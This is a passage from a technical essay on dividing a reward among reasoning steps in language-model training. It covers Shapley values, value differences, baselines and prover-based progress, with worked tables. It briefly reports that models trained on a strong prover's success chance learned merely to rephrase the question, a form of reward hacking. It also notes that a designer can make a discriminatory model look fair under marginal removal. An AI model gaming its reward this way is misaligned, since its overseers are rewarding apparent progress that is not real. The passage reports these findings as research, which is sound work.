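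In the ticket example, if the empty coalition counts as a run, the shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Steps 2 and 3 affect every coalition in the same way, but they get different shares because the rule never evaluates steps 1 and 3 without step 2. That coalition would show that step 3 could have replaced step 2.

The shares add up to 0.9 here only by coincidence. With three steps, this formula balances only if step 1 adds as much to step 2 alone as it adds to steps 2 and 3 together. If step 2 alone had a value of 0.1 and everything else stayed the same, the shares would be 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which add up to 1.0 when there is only 0.9 to divide. The formula guarantees neither symmetry nor budget balance, although Nath and colleagues describe their restriction as preserving the core fairness guarantees. They rescale the shares to a fixed total before training, which restores budget balance but breaks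 additivity.

Dubey, who used hypothetical facilities to give another derivation of the Shapley value, extends that derivation to games where some coalitions can't form, but the extension doesn't cover this case. It requires that any table of values for the remaining coalitions can be reproduced by essentially one set of facilities, each with one of those coalitions as its users. The runs of a three-step chain don't meet this requirement, because facilities can reproduce the table only if step 1 adds the same amount to step 2 as to steps 2 and 3 together. This is the same condition under which the shares happened to balance.

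Cao and colleagues reduce computation while keeping budget balance. They arrange the units in nested groups and use a value that the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977. They measure a unit's contribution by varying which members of its own group are present, while every other group is either entirely present or entirely absent. This is equivalent to averaging the unit's contribution over the orders in which each group's members arrive consecutively. With the two solutions as a group, the shares are 0.45, 0.225 and 0.225.

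*SSVPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead reorders the steps of a response into alternative chains and measures what each step adds to them. This takes the Shapley value's imagined sequence of arrivals literally. Doing so is harmless with towns, since a waterworks for A and B costs the same whichever town signed up first. But a chain in which "x = 4" appears before x is defined may be worth less than the same lines in their usual order.

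The table then needs a value for every ordered list of steps, and three steps form 16 such lists but only 8 sets. *The extended Shapley value for generalized cooperative games under precedence constraints* proposes a Shapley value for games where the order of entry affects a coalition's worth and some orders are impossible. Order also creates a problem with the total to be shared. Suppose that a chain with a solution before the equation leads to the right answer only 70% of the time, even with all three steps present. Four of the six orders begin with a solution. Contributions add up to 0.9 in two orders and 0.6 in the other four, so the average shares add up to 0.7. The rule therefore divides the average gain of six chains, although the model wrote only one of them.

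*Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models* (2022) treats a sequence of n words as a game with 2n players, one for the presence of each word and one for its position. The paper gives the scrambled sentence "film the good very is" as an example. Most models, like most people, would still judge it positive, so positions should get little credit in sentiment classification. They should get more in tasks that depend on syntax. Mathematical reasoning is presumably closer to those tasks, since a derivation fails if its steps are in the wrong order.

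The remaining option is to keep some steps and let the model write the rest, as in the ticket example. *SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this for negotiations and other social conversations, with the model's utterances as the players. To value a coalition, it rebuilds the conversation from the chosen utterances and the partner's replies to them. The model and a simulated partner then continue until the conversation ends, and the coalition's value is the average score of two such continuations. With up to 200 coalitions per conversation, dividing one reward can take 400 simulated conversations.

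In this method the model continues after the kept utterances and doesn't fill the gaps between them. Cao and colleagues mention filling the gaps as the ideal, with the units in S fixed and the others sampled from the policy, but use blanks as a practical approximation. Filling the gaps makes the result depend on what goes into each one. It is also awkward, because a model that writes from left to right has no direct way to write a new step 2 that fits an existing step 3.

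Letting the model continue suits outcome rewards best, because there is always a final answer to check. It also links the table to the training formula, since when S consists of the first k steps, v(S) is the expected value of the unfinished response at that point, the same V that appears in the advantage. The total to divide is therefore an average over newly sampled endings, so it can differ from the reward that this particular response received.

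### What precedence constraints do

Only four of the eight coalitions in the ticket example occurred as the model wrote its reasoning: no steps, the first step, the first two steps, and all three. The other four, such as step 3 alone, are included only because they are needed to compute the Shapley values.

In games with precedence constraints, some players can join only after others. *The Shapley Value and Games with Hierarchies* (Algaba and van den Brink, 2019) describes a value that Ulrich Faigle and Walter Kern proposed for these games in 1992. A coalition is feasible if it includes everyone its members have to follow, and only feasible coalitions have a worth. An order is admissible if it respects the constraints. Faigle and Kern's value gives each player the average of their marginal contributions over the admissible orders.

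If every step must follow all the earlier ones, only the order 1, 2, 3 is admissible. The average then has a single term, so the shares are the value differences of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.

Faigle and Kern also prove a uniqueness theorem that keeps budget balance, additivity (in the slightly stronger form of linearity) and the dummy axiom, but replaces symmetry with an axiom called hierarchical strength. Symmetry splits a coalition's dividend equally among its members, whereas hierarchical strength divides it in proportion to the number of admissible orders in which each member arrives last. In a fully ordered chain, the coalition's last member therefore gets the whole dividend.

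Whether step 3 is a dummy also depends on which coalitions the table includes. It isn't a dummy in the table of all eight coalitions, because it adds 0.6 to step 1 when step 2 is absent. If the table includes only the four feasible coalitions, step 3 never adds anything, so the dummy axiom requires its share to be zero. The Shapley value's 0.2 for the full table and the value difference of 0 for the feasible table therefore both satisfy the axiom.

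### Written order and logical order

Step 3 is written after step 2 but doesn't depend on it. Both solutions depend only on the equation, so if the constraints express logical dependence, two orders are admissible, 1-2-3 and 1-3-2. The equation gets 0.3 in both orders, and each solution gets 0.6 in one order and 0 in the other, so every step averages 0.3. Equal division happens to give the same result here.

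This version has a weakness that Algaba and van den Brink illustrate with players who contribute nothing. Suppose players 1 and 2 are both necessary for a gain of 1, and neither has to follow the other. Each gets 1/2. Now add a line of useless players, where the first must follow player 1 and each of the others must follow the one before it. With m players in total, player 1's share falls to 1/m and player 2's rises to (m − 1)/m. The useless players get nothing, but because they must all follow player 1, player 1 comes before player 2 in most of the admissible orders, and the credit in each order goes to whichever of the two comes later.

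In a chain of reasoning, those players would be padding. If two facts are equally necessary and eight empty remarks follow from one of them, that fact's share would fall from a half to a tenth. Algaba and van den Brink describe the hierarchical solution, which restores the even split by counting orders among only the members of each coalition. In a fully ordered chain the problem doesn't arise, because padding never changes which of two steps comes later.

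Even in a fully ordered chain, respecting the order doesn't by itself mean that each step must receive its value difference. A rival approach, the permission value, lets every coalition form, but a member whose predecessors are missing contributes nothing. Step 2 without step 1, for example, has the same value as no steps. The permission value is the ordinary Shapley value of the table after this change, and it gives the three steps 0.6, 0.3 and 0. In any fully ordered chain, it splits each step's value difference equally between that step and all the earlier ones. Step 1, the equation, therefore keeps its own 0.3 and gets half of the 0.6 added by step 2, the first solution.

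This has some merit, since an equation has to be written down before it can be solved. But the permission value also satisfies an axiom that, when additional players never lower the total, each player gets at least as much as any player who has to come later. Suppose a chain opens with "Let me think about this carefully", which leaves the chance of success at 0.1, and the next line raises it to 1. The permission value splits the 0.9 gain equally, giving each line 0.45. That may be a fair description of power in a company hierarchy, where a manager can block a subordinate's work, but it is a poor description of what the opening line contributed.

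### Asymmetric Shapley values

In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) argue against symmetry in a related field, which explains a model's predictions by its inputs. If one input completely determines another, the two carry the same information, so symmetry requires splitting the credit between them. Someone who knows which input causes the other may prefer to credit only the cause. Frye and colleagues therefore drop symmetry and keep the other three axioms. They use Weber's random-order values and set the probability of each order from causal knowledge.

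They tested the idea on census data, with a neural network that predicts whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars. Age, sex, native country and race had to come before eight other features, such as education and marital status, and all orders that met this condition were equally likely. Sex had a fairly small Shapley value but the largest asymmetric value of all the features. This is because sex helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, and the ordinary Shapley value gives the credit to those features instead.

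According to *shapr* (2025), a description of software for calculating such values, both asymmetric values and a related causal version start from a partial ordering that the user specifies. Frye and colleagues note that the full causal structure of a dataset is rarely known, but that when it is, their method reduces to a single order. Language models are unusual because the causal order of the writing is completely known, since the model produces each step from only the problem and the earlier steps.

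Even when the order is known, we still have to choose a direction. Frye and colleagues distinguish explanations by root causes, which put causes before their effects, from explanations by immediate causes, which put effects first. Both satisfy the same three axioms. The table shows how much the results in the ticket example depend on the choice of orders.

| Orders in the average | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
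|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2-3 (value differences) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1-2-3 and 1-3-2 (logical dependence) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| All six (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3-2-1 (last step first) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |

### The case for value differences

All four rows satisfy budget balance, dummy and additivity, so these axioms give no reason to prefer the first. The best argument for it comes from how training works. An update changes how likely the model is to write step 2 after the problem and step 1. Step 2's share should therefore be how much it changed the chance of success when it was written, before step 3 existed.

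Value differences are an answer to that question, and later text can't change them, whereas it can change a step's Shapley value. If the model stops after step 2, each of the two steps has a Shapley value of 0.45. If it goes on to repeat the solution, step 2's Shapley value falls to 0.2, although the model wrote the same line in the same context with the same effect. The value difference for step 2 is 0.6 in both cases.

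Reinforcement learning provides another reason, unrelated to fairness. Ielanskyi and colleagues build on RUDDER, an earlier method for delayed rewards. In RUDDER, a redistribution of the reward is defined as optimal if the expected sum of future rewards is zero at every point. Value differences meet this definition. After step 1, the chance of success is 0.4, which is the average over everything the model might write next. Some continuations raise it and others lower it, but the average change is zero. With Shapley shares, the expected sum can be above zero. After steps 1 and 2, the right answer is already certain, but a repetition would still get 0.2.

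Computing value differences also requires far fewer table entries than computing the Shapley value. A chain of 18 steps requires only 19 values, one for each point between steps and one for each end. Estimating each value can still take many sampled completions. Ielanskyi and colleagues avoid sampling by using the probability that the model assigns to a known correct answer and a reference solution after each segment. This takes much less computation, but it underestimates the value when the model is working toward a correct solution that differs from the reference.

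### When the steps could have come in another order

The strongest complaint against value differences is that they depend on the order of the steps even when that order is arbitrary. Steps 1 and 2 each have a value of 0.4 alone, and together they have a value of 1. Suppose they were two independent facts, both needed for the answer. Value differences would give 0.3 to whichever fact the model wrote first and 0.6 to the other. Averaging over both orders gives each fact 0.45, which seems more sensible.

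But training uses many responses, and the model may vary the order. If half of its responses begin with the first fact, value differences also give each fact 0.45 on average. If nine in ten do, the first fact averages 0.33 and the second 0.57. Across responses, value differences therefore behave like a random-order value that weights each order by how often the policy uses it, at least as long as the order doesn't affect the chance of success. Shapley averaging weights all orders equally, including those the model would never use, such as solving the equation before setting it up.

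So the case for averaging is stronger when the aim is to explain which ideas a finished solution rests on. Ielanskyi and colleagues similarly distinguish attribution, which identifies what contributed to producing a particular text, from credit assignment, which identifies what contributed to its reward. In training, writing one fact first and writing the other second are separate decisions made in different contexts, so giving them unequal credit is not a contradiction. It becomes a practical problem if the model nearly always uses the same order, because the second fact then gets the larger share nearly every time and nothing in the data shows that the order was arbitrary.

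### Steps that are partly present

The Aumann-Shapley rule looks like another way around the problem of order, because it increases all quantities together and nobody goes first. But for steps that are either in or out, it gives the Shapley value again, by the agreement theorem of Sun and Sundararajan. The reason lies in the formula for the expected coalition value, which Owen published in 1972 as the multilinear extension. If qᵢ is the independent probability that step i takes part, the formula is

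f(q₁, …, qₙ) = Σ v(S) × ∏ qᵢ (for i in S) × ∏ (1 − qⱼ) (for j not in S)

The function f is linear in each probability separately, so its slope with respect to qᵢ is the expected difference step i makes when the other steps take part at random. The Aumann-Shapley path raises all the probabilities from 0 to 1 together, so at time t every other step takes part with probability t. Step i's share is the average of this expected difference over all t.

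If each step arrives independently at a uniformly random time between 0 and 1, then at time t every other step has arrived with probability t, as on the path. The average amount a step adds when it arrives is therefore its Aumann-Shapley share. Every order of arrival is also equally likely, so this average is also the step's Shapley value.

The ticket example confirms this. At time t, both solutions are absent with probability (1 − t)², in which case the equation adds 0.3. Otherwise it adds 0.6. Its expected contribution is therefore 0.6 − 0.3(1 − t)², which averages 0.5 as t goes from 0 to 1. Step 2 adds 0.3 if both other steps are absent, 0.6 if the equation is the only other step present, and zero otherwise. Its expected contribution is 0.3(1 − t)² + 0.6t(1 − t), which averages 0.2.

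The same function also gives value differences if we follow another path, raising q₁ from 0 to 1, then q₂, then q₃. Sun and Sundararajan prove that, for multilinear functions, the shares from any path can also be found by averaging over orders with some set of probabilities. Allowing partial participation therefore adds no new rules, and a developer still has to choose the orders.

Their agreement theorem also has a converse. If the Aumann-Shapley and Shapley-Shubik rules agree between every pair of starting and end points, the function must be multilinear, apart from terms that each depend on a single variable. This matters if "partly present" means something other than a probability. For example, a developer could make a step partly present by scaling the numbers that represent its tokens inside the model. The model's response to a half-strength step needn't lie halfway between the values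 with and without the step, so the Aumann-Shapley shares could differ from the Shapley value.

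## What is a step's contribution measured against?

To value a coalition of reasoning steps, a developer must replace the steps outside it with a baseline, such as blank text or new lines from some model. Cost-sharing theory has an obvious baseline, since a town that stays out of a waterworks uses none of its water, but reasoning steps have no equivalent. The choice of baseline fixes v(none), the value when nothing of the original chain remains, and therefore also the total that the steps share, v(all) − v(none). The axioms don't determine which baseline to use, because they take the coalition values as given.

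### Two steps that must both be right

Suppose a model has to add the cost of the adults' tickets to the cost of the children's. Step 1 works out the first amount, step 2 works out the second, and the answer is right only if both are. Let x₁ be 1 if step 1 is right and 0 if it is wrong, and likewise x₂ for step 2. When a step is missing, the baseline supplies a replacement, which is right with probability q₁ for step 1 and q₂ for step 2, independently. The four coalition values are then

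v(none) = q₁q₂, v(1) = x₁q₂, v(2) = q₁x₂, v(both) = x₁x₂

Step 1 adds x₁q₂ − q₁q₂ when it comes first and x₁x₂ − q₁x₂ when it comes second. Its Shapley share is the average of the two:

φ₁ = ½ (x₁ − q₁)(x₂ + q₂)

Step 2's share is ½ (x₂ − q₂)(x₁ + q₁), and the two shares add up to x₁x₂ − q₁q₂. The table applies these formulas to a response in which both steps are right. The success rates are invented, and the first row assumes that a blank always makes the answer wrong.

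| Baseline | q₁ | q₂ | Step 1 | Step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank text | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The model before training | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| The current model | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| A strong solver | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Each row shows the same response divided by the same rule. Step 1 gets the larger share when measured against the model before training, because that model usually got the first amount wrong. The current model rarely gets it wrong, so step 2 gets three times as much as step 1 when measured against the current model.

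The choice of rule can matter less than the choice of baseline. With the current model as the baseline, switching from the Shapley value to value differences lowers step 1's share from 0.15 to 0.1. Keeping the Shapley value but switching the baseline to the earlier model changes the share by 0.3. The rule matters much more when the baseline is blank text. Value differences then give the steps 0 and 1, while the Shapley value gives each a half. Value differences give step 1 a share of (x₁ − q₁)q₂, which differs from its Shapley share by ½ (x₁ − q₁)(x₂ − q₂), so the two rules converge as the baseline gets closer to what the model wrote.

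### What zero credit means

When the baseline is blank text, a share of zero means that the step did no better than blank text, on average over the coalitions. This baseline gives little information about failures. If step 1 is wrong and step 2 is right, the total and both shares are 0, so the shares don't distinguish the error from the correct step. When the baseline is the current model, the total is −0.4, with −0.6 for step 1 and 0.2 for step 2.

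Cao and colleagues, who replace missing text with empty spaces, set v(none) to 0 by definition. Their other values come from a reward model trained on human comparisons between responses. These comparisons don't fix a zero point, because adding the same constant to every score leaves all preferences unchanged. But if v(none) stays at 0 and every other score rises by c, the share of each of the n steps rises by c/n. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), a review of methods for explaining predictions, warns of a similar problem when researchers set missing inputs to zero, since zero can be an arbitrary value.

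Measuring a step against a fresh sample from the current policy makes a score of zero more useful, because it then means the step was as good as what the model usually writes there. A step that the model always gets right therefore receives no credit, even if it is essential. The credits for all the steps in a response add up to the reward minus the model's average success on the problem, so this total averages zero over many responses. The total for a correct response shrinks as the model improves, falling from 0.6 to 0.1 if average success rises from 0.4 to 0.9.

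A single fresh sample may be unusually good or bad, so a developer would want several. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that if the replacements don't depend on which inputs are kept, the Shapley shares against a distribution of baselines equal the average of the shares against each baseline. The developer can therefore sample alternative responses, compute the shares against each, and average the results.

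When the baseline is a fixed reference policy, such as the model before training, a step scores zero if it is no better than the reference. The steps' scores add up, on average, to the current model's lead over the reference, so the total grows as training succeeds. The reference still has to be sensible. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) scores the actions of language-model agents by comparing two policies, and its experiments suggest that the reference should be neither too close to the agent's policy nor too far from it.

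Measuring steps against a strong solver leaves almost no reward to divide among the steps of a correct response, because the solver would have succeeded anyway. A step's credit of zero then means only that the solver can still reach the answer after that step, so a mistake it can easily repair also gets zero.

### One path with two divisions of credit

In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) show the effect of the baseline in DoorKey, a small grid world where an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in the next room. They took one optimal path of 13 actions and estimated each action's Shapley share twice, using a different policy each time to supply the replacement actions.

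The actions share credit almost evenly when they are measured against a policy that acts at random, because every action had to be right and a random agent is unlikely to get any of them right. Actions after the door opens get somewhat less credit, since a random agent sometimes reaches the goal from there by chance.

The other baseline is a navigator that heads for the goal by the shortest path and ignores walls. It would have made the same moves after the door, so those moves get almost no credit. The credit goes in equal parts to picking up the key, opening the door and the moves in the first room that the navigator would not have made. Picking up the key earns no reward itself, but under both baselines it gets about as much credit as opening the door five steps later.

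The two-step formula explains both results. When all steps must be right, each step's share contains the factor xᵢ − qᵢ, however many steps there are. If every qᵢ is close to 0, the shares are nearly equal, and if some qᵢ is 1, a correct action at that step gets nothing.

Li and colleagues also had to decide when to keep a recorded action after replacing an earlier one. If the replacement sends the agent to a different square, the recorded next move may run it into a wall. They reuse a recorded action only if the agent is in the same state as when it originally took that action. Otherwise, the current policy chooses the action.

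In a grid, an agent can leave the recorded path and return to it, but in a chain of reasoning, a changed step stays in the history of every later step. Applied to text, the same procedure would therefore make the model rewrite everything after the first replaced step, unless the replacement matched the original word for word. A coalition's value would then depend only on how many opening steps it keeps without a gap. With the current policy as the baseline, the Shapley value of the resulting game is the permission value, which gives earlier steps a share of the credit for later ones.

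### Measuring progress with another solver

Developers can also measure a step by how much it helps somebody else. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, call this other solver the prover. If the prover μ takes over after some step, it has a certain chance of reaching the right answer, and the step's progress is the change in that chance:

A^μ(step) = (μ's chance of success after the step) − (μ's chance before it)

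*Rewarding Progress* measures a step's contribution by how much the step changes the chance that a separate policy, the prover, will complete the solution correctly. The paper trains a model, a *process advantage verifier*, to predict this change, and adds the prediction, multiplied by a constant, to the outcome reward. Over a finished response, the changes add up to the response's reward minus the prover's chance of success at the start.

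Setlur and colleagues did not use the model being trained as its own prover, for two reasons. Adding the model's own value differences to the outcome reward gives the same expected update as the outcome reward alone, apart from a constant factor. And on problems where the model almost always fails, its chance of success hardly changes no matter what it writes.

A simple way to get a stronger prover is to let the model write K completions and count a success if any is right. If a single completion succeeds with probability p, this *best-of-K* prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. The table shows the contribution, measured with this prover, of a step that raises p from 0.1 to 0.3.

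| K | Chance before | Chance after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

A moderately stronger prover doubles the measured progress, and a very strong one nearly erases it. Setlur and colleagues observed this pattern in a toy task where the model had to produce a hidden sequence of tokens. Provers of moderate strength helped, while weaker and stronger ones gave almost every step zero progress. When they used provers to guide a search for solutions to mathematics problems, the best-of-4 prover outperformed both best-of-2 and best-of-32.

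A prover's usefulness depends on more than its strength. In their theorem, the guaranteed improvement grows with how much the prover's progress varies among the steps the model might write, and shrinks if the prover ranks those steps in the opposite order to the model's own chances of success. A weaker prover can meet both conditions. When they searched with a 27-billion-parameter model, a 9-billion-parameter prover worked better than a 27-billion one. In reinforcement learning, a 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for training both a 2-billion and a 9-billion model. Final accuracy was more than 7 percentage points higher than with training on a predicted outcome alone, and the models reached the same accuracy in about a sixth of the training iterations. The iteration count excludes the completions needed to train the verifier, and counting that kind of computation reversed the result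 in Singh and colleagues' test.

A strong prover doesn't give every step a share of zero, though. If it solves a problem 95% of the time and the response ends with a wrong answer, the shares must add up to −0.95. A prover that can repair every earlier mistake puts nearly all of this blame on the last line, where the wrong answer appears, and very little on the line where the reasoning went wrong.

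The reward should also be the change in the prover's chance of success, rather than the chance itself. Setlur and colleagues found that training on a strong prover's chance of success produced models that only rephrased the question. The prover can still solve the rephrased question, so the rephrasing scores highly without making any progress.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) gives a small example in which the same mistake leads to the wrong solution. A solver chooses left or right twice, and its reward depends on both choices. If it goes left first, it earns 1 for then going left and 0 for going right. If it goes right first, it earns 2/3 for then going left and 1/2 for going right, so the best plan is to go left twice. The prover goes left first but then always goes right, so it earns nothing by itself.

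| Plan | True reward | Sum of the prover's expected rewards | Sum of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, left | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| right, left | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

Adding up the prover's expected rewards makes the worse plan look better, because the prover would waste the opportunity that going left creates. Summing the changes in those rewards instead gives each plan's true reward, because the intermediate values cancel. But if the update for the first choice used only that choice's own share rather than the sum, it would still favour going right, by 1/2 to 0.

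A prover built from the model itself is also limited by what the model can solve. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) uses a best-of-4 prover made from a fixed reference policy and estimates its chance of success from sampled completions. Four attempts can raise a small chance of success, but if the reference policy fails from every point, so does the prover, and every step's progress is zero. Such a prover is most useful on problems the model solves occasionally.

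### The dispute over missing inputs

Researchers who divide a model's prediction among its inputs have argued about baselines for years. One widely used method, integrated gradients, moves gradually from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x and adds up the effect of each coordinate along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫ ∂ᵢf(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt, for t from 0 to 1

This is the Aumann-Shapley rule with the baseline x′ as the starting point instead of zero demand. For images, a common baseline is a black image, so the path runs through darker versions of the original. A black pixel then has xᵢ − xᵢ′ = 0 and gets no credit, even if its blackness identifies the object. Likewise, a developer who gradually weakens a reasoning step has to choose what the step becomes at strength zero.

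Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, compare several methods that use the Shapley value but fill in missing inputs differently. The results differ so much that, in their view, the uniqueness theorem is no reason to choose any of them. They prefer a single explicit baseline and prove a uniqueness theorem for that method, but the theorem takes the baseline as given. They think the baseline should depend on what the explanation is for. For example, an applicant who was refused a loan can't become younger, so a baseline with the applicant's own age keeps age out of the explanation and leaves the credit to things the applicant can change.

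One of their examples has the same structure as the two-step problem. The value is x₁x₂, both inputs are 1, and each baseline input equals 1 with probability 0.5. If the baseline inputs are always equal, v(none) is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to share. If they are independent, v(none) is 0.25, which leaves 0.75. So the total to share depends on whether the solver tends to get both steps right together, not only on its success rate on each step.

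The main dispute is over whether the replacements should depend on the inputs that remain. *Conditional* removal draws replacements from cases that match the remaining inputs. *Marginal* removal, which many authors call interventional, draws them without regard to those inputs. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the inputs are independent.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores its second input, to argue for marginal removal. The two inputs are always equal, and they are equally likely to be 0 or 1. When both are 1, conditional removal gives each input a share of 0.25, because knowing either one reveals x₁ and raises the expected value from 0.5 to 1. With marginal removal, knowing x₂ doesn't change the expected value, so x₂ gets zero. A method can satisfy every axiom and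 still credit an input that the model never uses, because the dummy axiom applies to the table of coalition values, and x₂ is not a dummy in the conditional table.

The case for conditional removal is that it keeps the inputs realistic. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) also reports an argument by Aas and colleagues that no other approach is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) calls the choice between conditional and marginal removal a catch-22. Marginal removal can create impossible inputs. For example, if one input is the product of two others, replacing it alone breaks the relationship, and the model must predict on cases unlike any in its training data. Kumar and colleagues cite work showing that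 a model's designer can exploit this by making a discriminatory model behave fairly only on these artificial cases.

Conditional removal requires a model of how all the inputs depend on one another. It also lets redundant inputs change the shares. Adding an exact copy of input B to the data lowers the weight on input A's contribution without B from 1/2 to 1/3 and raises the weight on A's contribution alongside B from 1/2 to 2/3. The ticket chain had the same problem when the model repeated its solution.

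*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) replies to Janzing and colleagues. It agrees that removal should involve an intervention, but holds that setting an input to a value should also change that input's effects, while leaving its causes alone. Marginal removal, by contrast, ignores causal links between the inputs.

All three approaches apply to reasoning steps. Suppose step 1 makes a calculation that the model gets right half the time, and step 2 always repeats the result. Both steps are right in this response, so there is 0.5 to share. The table shows each step's Shapley share when the final answer copies step 1 and when it copies step 2.

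| Removal | Answer copies the calculation | Answer copies the repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Marginal | 0.5 and 0 | 0 and 0.5 |
| Causal | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

Conditional removal credits the repetition even when nothing depends on it, because a correct repetition is evidence of a correct calculation. Marginal removal gives the calculation no credit when the answer copies the repetition, even though the repetition came from the calculation. Causal removal avoids both results and is the easiest of the three to carry out with a language model. The model writes the missing steps in order, and the developer inserts each kept step in its original place. However, the inserted steps may contradict the new ones, so the inputs can still be unrealistic.

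Researchers still disagree about which baseline to use. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists random, conditional and interventional baselines as common options, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditional removal as standard and sets aside the marginal version.

### Credit that the records can't determine

Zhang deals with the choice of baseline by making it part of the definition of credit. A researcher has to declare a reference, which is a distribution q of alternative actions, and a protocol ρ, which covers the policy that continues afterwards, the length of the run, the checker and the treatment of randomness. The credit for an action a is then

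Δ(q; ρ) = E[ R with a − R with a′ ], where a′ comes from q and both runs start from the same state and follow ρ

Changing the reference or the continuation changes what is being measured, so two methods can give a step different credit without either being wrong. If q is the current policy and the same policy finishes both runs, Δ is the ordinary advantage, or value difference. If a prover supplies the alternative actions and finishes both runs, Δ is progress under that prover.

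Zhang proves that a researcher can estimate Δ without bias by restoring the state before the step, running both actions from there and averaging the difference in reward. Using the same random numbers in both runs may reduce the noise without changing the quantity being estimated. Restoring the state exactly is hard with language models because feeding the earlier text back into the model can give slightly different results from resuming the original computation. Zhang therefore recommends repeating supposedly identical runs to measure this variation.

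Without such experiments, even the sign of the credit can be impossible to determine. In Zhang's example, a coin flip that doesn't appear in the text decides which of two actions an agent takes, and the reward is always 1. The table shows what the other action would have earned in two possible worlds.

| Hidden flip | Action taken | Reward | Other action in world A | Other action in world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
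| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In world A, action 1 would always earn 1 and action 0 would earn 1/2 on average, so action 1 gets a credit of +1/2 relative to action 0. In world B the figures are reversed, so action 1's credit is −1/2. The records are identical in both worlds because they contain only the text, the action taken and its reward, so collecting more of them wouldn't reveal which world they came from.

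A developer can usually avoid this problem for a chain of pure reasoning, because the state before a step is the visible text and the model can continue from it with a different step. If an agent has already changed a database or sent an email, the developer has to restore the whole environment before trying the alternative.

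## How should credit be shared among steps that need, repeat or correct one another?

Choosing a baseline fixes the value of every coalition of steps. Rules that satisfy budget balance, dummy and additivity can then differ only in how they divide the dividends of coalitions with two or more members, which are the value that steps create or cancel together.

### Complements and substitutes

Two steps are complements if they add more together than they add separately, and substitutes if they add less. For steps i and j joining a coalition T that contains neither of them, the difference is

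v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

When T is empty, this is the pair's dividend. The same two steps can be complements alongside one set of steps and unrelated alongside another. In the ticket chain, step 1 is an equation, step 2 solves it and step 3 solves it again. The interaction between the equation and the first solution is +0.3 with no other step present, but 0 when the second solution is present, because the second solution has already supplied what the first would add. The two solutions are substitutes in both cases, with an interaction of −0.3 without the equation and −0.6 with it.

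| Coalition | Dividend | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Each step alone | 0.3 each | Any one line raises the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.4 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.3 | The equation tells the model what x counts |
| 1 and 3 | 0.3 | The same |
| 2 and 3 | −0.3 | The second solution repeats the first |
| All three | −0.3 | The equation can rescue a solution only once |

The Shapley value splits every row equally among the members. The equation gets 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.5, and each solution gets 0.3 + 0.15 − 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.2. *Player splitting, players merging, the Shapley set value* (Besner, 2018) describes the wider family. A *weighted Shapley value* gives each player a fixed weight and divides every dividend in proportion to the weights. A *Harsanyi payoff* can use different fractions in every coalition, as long as none is negative and they add up to one. The table applies five such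 divisions to the ticket chain. The fourth row treats the equation as twice as long as each solution.

| How each dividend is divided | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| All to the last member (value differences) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| All to the first member | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| In proportion to length | 0.55 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Gains equally, losses to the last member | 0.6 | 0.45 | −0.15 |

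The last row is appealing because it shares the gains from cooperation and charges redundancy to the line that repeated something. But it gives step 3 a negative share, and Weber's condition rules that out for a step that never lowers the value of any coalition. It also breaks additivity if a developer applies it as a general policy, because the fractions depend on the sign of the dividend. If one reward gives two steps a joint dividend of +1 and another gives them −1, the two cancel in the sum and neither step should get anything. Dividing the rewards separately would give the earlier step 0.5 and the later one −0.5.

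### An error and its repair

Suppose a model has a 0.6 chance of solving a problem. It makes a mistake that lowers the chance to 0.2, then writes a line that corrects the mistake and restores the chance to 0.6. Without the mistake, the correction would leave the chance at 0.6 because there would be nothing to correct.

v(none) = 0.6, v(error) = 0.2, v(repair) = 0.6, v(both) = 0.6

The error has a dividend of −0.4, the repair has 0, and their joint dividend is +0.4. By the definition above, they are complements, like an equation and its solution. Unlike with ordinary complements, though, the joint dividend only cancels the loss caused by the error.

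| Rule | Error | Repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Value differences | −0.4 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | +0.4 | 0.4 |

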